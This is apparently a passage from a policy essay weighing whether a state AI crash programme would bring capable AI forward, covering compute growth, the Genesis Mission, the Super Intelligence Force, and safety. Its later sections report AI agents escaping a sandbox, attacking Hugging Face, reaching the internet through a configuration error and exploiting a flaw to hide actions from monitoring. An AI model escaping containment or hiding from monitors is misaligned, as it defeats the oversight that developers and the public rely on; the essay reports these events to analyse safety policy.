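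Engineers also have to test their methods at smaller scales before they risk the largest run, and they can't do all these tests at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that each run can be at most five times as large as the last, every run takes 100 days, and engineers need 60 days between runs to study the results. Reaching a run 500 times as large then takes four runs and three pauses, or 580 days. With pauses of 120 days, it takes 760. Berg and Ho's schedule covered about 910 days, and the project would have had to install most of its chips in the same period. A larger budget could pay for more tests side by side, but engineers would still have to wait for the result of one run before designing the next.

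### Research by AI systems

AI systems that do research might loosen some of these limits. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) gives two examples from earlier that year. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, solved in a few hours a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. An internal OpenAI model then disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Jeannot believes such systems can explore many hypotheses in parallel and shorten the whole cycle from idea to result. But he considers it unproven that they can produce a fundamentally new way of thinking, and he warns that errors can build up when automated research runs in a closed loop.

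Both of his examples come from mathematics, where nobody needs a factory or a 100-day training run to test an idea. Much of AI research needs long runs. Suppose a year-long project consists of six months of human work on ideas and code and six months of computer experiments. If AI does the human part ten times as fast, the project takes 6.6 months instead of 12. Speeding up the human part further would save less than three more weeks, because the experiments would still take six months. Research by AI would therefore ease the shortage of skilled people more than the shortage of chips. It could even make chips scarcer, since the AI researchers need computers too.

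AI could also help by finding experiments that need less compute. The runs would then shrink too, and the gain could be much larger than in this example.

This may not favour a state programme, because private laboratories have the same tools and their faster research would bring the date forward anyway. If effective compute grew twenty-five-fold a year instead of fivefold, ten times the compute would save only 0.7 years. But a state with far more computers could run far more AI researchers, whose discoveries might speed up later research. The formula assumes steady growth, so it would understate the gain from such a feedback loop.

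Without a strong feedback loop of this kind, adding an Apollo-sized sum to today's private spending would probably save between a few weeks and three months. Pooling the companies' computers could save about a year of growth in compute, or perhaps two if the state used most of them for one training run and the power, staff and tests were ready in time. This would probably bring AI's abilities forward by less time, because better methods would have supplied part of the improvement anyway.

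### The Genesis Mission

The American government has not set up anything of that kind. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. President Trump ordered a different programme on 24 November 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Members of the administration also likened its scale to Apollo's, according to *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

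The order mostly concerns the use of AI in science. It directed the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, and to list at least 20 problems for researchers to tackle with it in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and materials. The department had 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The mission's goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The order also mentions accelerating AI development, but it provided no money and made the work depend on funding from Congress.

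In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected the first 278 projects from a call worth $293 million (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest will spend $60 million over three years on using AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department added 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Their subjects include a fusion device, the structure of RNA, geothermal reservoirs and the design of enzymes.

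About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission by its first anniversary, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies had promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models, and about 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium. At their third-quarter rate, the four technology firms spend as much as the agencies' total commitment in a little over two days.

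Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting its impact. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 fiscal year, but both houses of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November offered about $468 million for work related to the mission. Gil disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for the mission in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

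Genesis may well speed up some of the sciences it supports. It will probably do very little to bring forward more capable AI, because it spends little compared with the AI industry and most of its projects use AI to study other subjects.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes him as saying it will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Clayton leads it with three other officials: the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

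The force's main task so far is to write a report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's proper role. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it will not be a research laboratory. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that it will review how organisations report breaches and hacks to the government and suggest better responses under existing powers. The account mentions no budget for research or computers. Clayton gave a familiar reason for urgency: "The risk of not being first is high."

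If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. The Justice Department has also set up its own task force, which will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's job as coordinating investigations and prosecutions, protecting American AI technology from misuse and advising on rules that support innovation.

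## Whether AI development resembles the Cold War programmes

The estimates of how much time a state could save rest on only one assumption, that AI improves as developers use more computers. Anyone who expects AI to repeat the history of the bomb or the Moon landing must also assume that the basic science is already known, that the project has a recognisable end, and that one national effort would beat several private ones. The people who have proposed such projects disagree about much of this, and they don't all want the same project.

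### The proposals

The best-known call for a state project is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The commission asks Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Although it invoked the Manhattan Project, the commission would leave the work with private companies. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre firms, and the Secretary of Defense would give their supplies a "DX" rating, which means those orders are filled before others. The recommendation includes no sum or date.

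In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at Los Alamos that the atomic bomb was developed in two and a half years and called AI "the next Manhattan Project", according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports that he called for a "Manhattan Project 2" later that week, with a co-founder of OpenAI at his side. His department planned to promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI, according to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. In Wright's version, then, the government helps with electricity and laboratories while companies build the models.

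Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the state to go much further. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the government would suddenly grasp what was coming and take charge, and that the leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily", a word he put in ironic quotation marks. He thought the core research team, a few hundred people, would move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028. The laboratories were still separate companies in December 2026, but the period he gave had only just begun.

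Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, prefer Apollo as the model in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They fear that a secret military project would make Americans distrust AI, as many came to distrust nuclear power, and that it could start a race to build power stations and data centres, which China builds very quickly. They want a public, civilian programme that would spread AI through the economy, develop useful applications, study neglected technical approaches, pay for safety research, collect data, expand energy supply and conduct diplomacy with China.

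Apollo is an odd name for this plan, because NASA had one goal and the scholarships and spin-offs were by-products. With seven aims, the plan looks more like American energy research after 1973, which had conflicting goals. It may still be sensible for a technology with thousands of uses, but Apollo's record isn't evidence that the plan would work quickly.

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* (2026) after the US government used export controls in June 2026 to shut down Fable 5, which he calls the leading AI model. He argues that if such models decide which countries are rich and safe, and Washington can cut its allies off without warning, the allies need their own. No single ally could afford this, so he suggests that the European Union, Canada and Australia start together. They would commit most of the money, staff and computers in advance, so that the United States couldn't buy members off one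 at a time. Leicht has long been sceptical of such projects, and he expects some readers to take his essay as proof that this one can't be done.

His coalition would be trying to catch up rather than to make the technology arrive sooner, so it would resemble the Soviet bomb project more than the American one. It would know which methods work and could skip many dead ends. But the leaders would keep advancing. If their training compute grows fivefold a year, a coalition that takes three years to match today's largest system will finish with 1/125 of the compute the leaders have by then.

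### The objections to the comparison

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) gives the fullest list of objections to the comparison. It argues that the bomb project succeeded because of five unusual circumstances, none of which applied to AI. Physicists had already done the hard scientific work, and the remaining technical problem was narrow. War and emigration had gathered the experts in one country under one authority. The government spent an extraordinary amount, and the staff were terrified of a German bomb.

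Their point about money has held up worst. They imagined that the whole world might spend as much on AI as the Manhattan Project had cost, but over several decades. Each of the four big technology firms now plans to spend more in 2026 than the Manhattan Project did in its peak year, scaled to the size of today's American economy. Their point about people holds up better, since AI experts work for competing companies and few would accept the secrecy of Los Alamos.

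Martin and Halina do see one likeness, that inventors lose control of what they invent. In the Franck Report, physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in the war, but the government used it anyway. In 2026 War on the Rocks, an American magazine on military affairs, raised a different problem of control. An elected president decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the armed forces guard them closely. The heads of a few companies decide when to release an AI model, and their business depends on as many people as possible using it.

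The historian Adam Tooze also contrasts the civil servants, soldiers and scientists who ran the Manhattan Project with the businessmen with large conflicts of interest who run AI development. At first they funded AI with their companies' own cash, but they increasingly use Wall Street's. The Manhattan Project began an era of state-funded university research that Tooze says the Trump administration opposes.

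These objections mainly concern who should control AI, and a technology can arrive early even if it is badly controlled. But the source of funding also affects how soon it arrives. Eisenhower kept paying for the CORONA satellite through twelve failures because he needed its photographs, whereas investors who doubt they will be repaid can withdraw after one bad quarter.

### The runway test

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) offers a way to judge whether a field is ready for a crash programme. A field reaches the "runway" when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can divide the remaining work into engineering problems. Before then, money helps little. Levin and Maas argue that even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its national income on nuclear weapons research in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to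 divide up the work. They say the field lacked "surface area", their term for how easily many people can work on a problem at once.

AI might not yet have reached the "runway", the stage at which a large budget would greatly speed up progress towards AGI. In 2020, Levin and Maas thought this was the most likely case. AI might already be on the runway, if larger versions of existing systems are enough to reach AGI. Or there might be no runway, because AGI will arrive suddenly with one last cheap idea and a large budget will never have been much use. Levin and Maas suggest six signals for telling these cases apart.

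| Signal that AI is on the runway | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers can list the sub-problems that add up to AGI | Disputed: companies enlarge known designs, but Chessen and Martell think important kinds of data are missing |
| Resources have a known relation to results | Partial: analysts can turn money into computing power, but less reliably into abilities |
| Progress depends on capital more than on rare talent | Strong, though engineers who can manage the largest training runs are scarce |
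| Each obstacle has several possible solutions | Mixed: many laboratories, but mostly similar methods |
| Tests give quick answers | Mixed: hours for some mathematical problems, months for a large training run |
| Well-informed organisations change their behaviour | Strong: four firms plan to spend $720–740 billion in a year |

The last signal has changed the most. In 2020 Levin and Maas noted that no AI laboratory had secured a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. They reasoned that those companies would be investing far more if anybody could make a convincing case that AGI was close. The companies are now investing far more, which suggests either that AI is on the runway or that the companies believe it is.

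This evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the spending serves paying customers. That spending shows that today's products sell, which could be true even if AGI needs an idea nobody has had. Well-informed sponsors can also be wrong. Levin and Maas themselves cite DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative as a case where an agency wrongly thought it was on the runway.

Others disagree about how much science remains to be done. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues that AI already relies on known mathematics and designs, and that the remaining innovation lies in refining them, obtaining chips and adapting models to particular uses. In *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, Burnham and Fixler (2025) respond to politicians like Wright that the bomb came from decades of open science rather than three years of work. They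 want steady funding for basic research, and they think China has understood the need for it better than America has.

Nuclear fission was known before the Manhattan Project began, but not all the science was done. In October 1942 the project's physicists knew how much material a bomb needed only to within a factor of ten. They did, however, have a theory that let them identify what they still needed to find out. AI developers have much less theory to guide them. Barnett and Scher, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from AI, go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), claiming that the field has little to no understanding of how its systems function. Developers have built more capable systems anyway, so the science is more adequate for making AI powerful than for making it safe.

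Even if AI has reached the stage where a concentrated effort could greatly speed up its development, a state may have little to add. Levin and Maas define a sprint as an effort with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, and they assumed that only a few rich governments could afford one. Companies have already started the sprint, and no government could spend ten times as much as they do.

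### A finish line

After the first atomic test, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew that it had worked. By contrast, Martin and Halina point out that researchers don't agree on how they would recognise AGI and still argue about what counts as intelligence in animals. The U.S.-China Economic and Security ReviewOmmission defines AGI by two different standards, being at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and surpassing the sharpest minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard years before the second. If a system outperformed good professionals in 95 of 100 kinds of work but failed at the other five, the race would not be over by the commission's definition, though the economy would already have changed profoundly.

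Picking a narrower goal may not help a government advance machine intelligence. Martin and Halina accept that success is usually clear when a system has one task, such as recognising faces. But the Autonomous Land Vehicle of the 1980s also had clear goals, and its builders met them with low-risk techniques that did little for machine intelligence.

AI can keep improving under vague goals because companies sell each version and build the next. Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI development to the spread of electrical grids, which grew piece by piece without a completion date. But vague goals would make a crash programme for AI hard to judge. Its sponsor couldn't tell when to stop paying, and historians couldn't work out how many years it had saved, because they would have no agreed date of arrival to compare with the date expected without the programme.

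### What a rival would add

In the missile programmes, fear of the Soviet Union made officials spend more freely and accept imperfect weapons. AI companies already spend freely and release imperfect products because they fear each other. Fear of a foreign rival would therefore change less than it did in 1957. It might still prompt a government to arrange permits, power stations and priority for chips, which companies can't arrange themselves.

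Copying further reduces what a country can gain by racing. Chessen and Martell describe the spread of modern AI methods since 2017 as rapid and irreversible, and they expect attempts to restrict the knowledge to fail. Suppose China can reproduce any American advance in six months. A programme that brings an advance forward by a year gives everyone the technology a year sooner, but America's lead is still six months. The lead grows only if the programme also slows copying, for example by keeping its methods secret. Secrecy would also hinder American researchers, who learn from published work too, and it may not prevent copying, since it didn't stop Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project.

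Rivalry can also start a race that neither side would have chosen. Levin and Maas describe how a government that believes it can sprint to AGI will assume its rival can too, and will begin at once even if it isn't sure the science is ready. The German bomb project and the missile gap show how badly a government can misjudge its opponent. Such a mistake would still raise budgets, and it could push two countries into an expensive and dangerous race years too early.

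### One project or several

Merging the American AI laboratories would pool their computers, which could give the combined project as much compute as a single laboratory would otherwise take another year or two to reach. The main drawback is that there would be fewer independent attempts, and the Manhattan Project's leaders had been glad to have several.

Competing companies are less like parallel approaches if they all rely on the same assumption. If five laboratories each have an independent 40 per cent chance of reaching a goal, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. Now suppose they all use the same method, which has a 50 per cent chance of being good enough, and that if it is, each laboratory has an independent 80 per cent chance of success. Each still has a 40 per cent chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 −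 0.2⁵), or 50 per cent.

In the second case, a sixth laboratory of the same kind adds almost nothing to the chance of success. A sixth that tries an unrelated method with a 20 per cent chance of success raises the overall chance from 50 to 60 per cent. These figures are invented, but Chessen and Martell think private funding is heavily concentrated on one family of designs, and they want the government to pay for others. Funding those other designs seems the best use of public money if the aim is to reach AGI sooner. Companies may have neglected them for good reason, so the government should start with cheap tests.

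Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the wider effects of merging Western AGI projects. A merger would apparently end the race between Western laboratories, but Forethought notes that teams inside a single project could still race each other, and that regulation could also reduce racing between companies. It adds that competitors have a reason to examine each other's systems for faults. Forethought finds it very unclear whether a merger would do more good than harm, but leans slightly against one because it would put too much power in too few hands.

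### Haste as a cost

The trade-off between time and cost counts only the money that a sponsor pays for speed. Speed in AI development also carries safety risks, as events in 2026 showed. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. The agents organised themselves on an unapproved message board, broke out and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task, as War on the Rocks recounts. In August, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

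In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after the company tightened security and blocked internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws the company hadn't known about. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

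The September pause lasted less than a month. Adding an Apollo-sized budget to today's private spending would bring growth in compute forward by little more than a month, so one or two such pauses across the industry would cancel the gain. But only one company paused, and its engineers used the time to repair its defences.

A sponsor who has promised to beat a rival will find it hard to allow pauses like these. NASA put safety ahead of Apollo's schedule only after the fire that killed three astronauts. An AI accident could harm people far beyond the project's staff. Suppose, with invented figures, that getting a new system a month sooner is worth $20 billion, but hurrying adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing $20 trillion. The added expected loss is also $20 billion, which cancels the gain.

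Some of the people who stand to gain most from rapid AI development have asked for it to slow down. War on the Rocks notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in June for the government to stop the deployment of risky models. His company first shared its Mythos 5 model with a limited group so that trusted organisations could repair weaknesses in their software. Tooze reports that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for limits on the pace of development, many people suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their market. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies equally to a crash programme, since the same companies would receive the contracts.

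President Trump doesn't share these fears and says nobody can hold the technology back, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). His government has relied on a voluntary agreement with the companies. They promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The pauses at OpenAI were the company's own decisions, and a national project would need someone with the authority to order a pause and no stake in the race.

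Barnett and Scher think an American national project to develop AI would be too dangerous to start. They expect it to lower the risk that criminals or terrorists misuse AI, since fewer people would have access to the technology, but they rate the risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and losing control of AI as high. They would prefer an international halt to the most advanced work until researchers can show that it is safe to continue.

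### A crash programme for safety

A government could instead use the money to speed up work on making AI safe. Chessen and Martell's plan includes heavy spending on safety and security research, along with protection of models against theft and rigorous testing for threats to national security. Barnett and Scher ask which safety research a national project should have ready for when AI systems can do such research themselves. Neither plan is a crash programme for safety alone, but such a programme would have some advantages over one for more capable AI.

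First, public money would make more difference to safety research. Companies gain from each new ability they can sell, but much of the benefit of safety research goes to other people, so companies are likely to spend too little on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world spends $1 billion a year on safety research and that this grows by half each year. A state that adds $10 billion multiplies the spending by 11, and the formula used earlier for compute gives ln 11 / ln 1.5, or almost six years saved. The $10 billion is about a twelfth of what Apollo's share of the economy would come to today. But the formula gives only the date when the same funding would have arrived anyway, not whether researchers would know what to do with it.

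Mission-driven funding with a deadline could suit part of the work on AI safety and security well. Keeping an AI agent inside a sandbox, recording what it does and protecting a model from theft are engineering problems whose solutions can be tested quickly. OpenAI's use of agents to attack its own defences resembles firing a rocket stage on a test stand, because each failure shows engineers something to fix. Several teams could try different methods side by side, and AI laboratories are obvious customers for whatever works.

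Agreeing on when an AI system is safe would be much harder than agreeing that the bomb worked, which one explosion proved. No number of trials without a failure can prove that an AI system is safe. If an agent stays in its sandbox in 1,000 independent trials, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that it escapes less than about 0.3 per cent of the time, which could still mean 3,000 escapes in a million runs. Showing with the same confidence that it escapes no more than once in a million runs would take about three million trials without an escape, and engineers would have to repeat them for each new model. The result would also hold only if real work resembled the trials.

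Outside inspectors face the same difficulty. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this. Verification could only have confirmed that those particular weaknesses had been fixed.

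For the deeper part of the problem, researchers lack both the science and the test. Barnett and Scher think it could take decades of dedicated research to gain enough assurance to continue AI development safely. If so, a safety programme with a five-year deadline would resemble the War on Cancer, whose sponsors promised a cure before biologists knew what made a cell malignant. A deadline could also do harm, because laboratories under pressure would choose tests they knew their models could pass. The looser method of ARPA's computing office, which gave able groups several years of money and few instructions, seems a better fit for research into how AI systems work.

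Barnett and Scher propose another goal, an "off switch", that a government could plan for more easily. It would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand, including ways to monitor specialised chips. Engineers could test much of it in advance, for instance by trying to hide a large training run from the monitors. It would give slower research time to catch up, though it wouldn't make any AI system safe. Its main weakness is political, since a halt in one country does little if the others carry on, and getting them to agree depends more on negotiation than on engineering.
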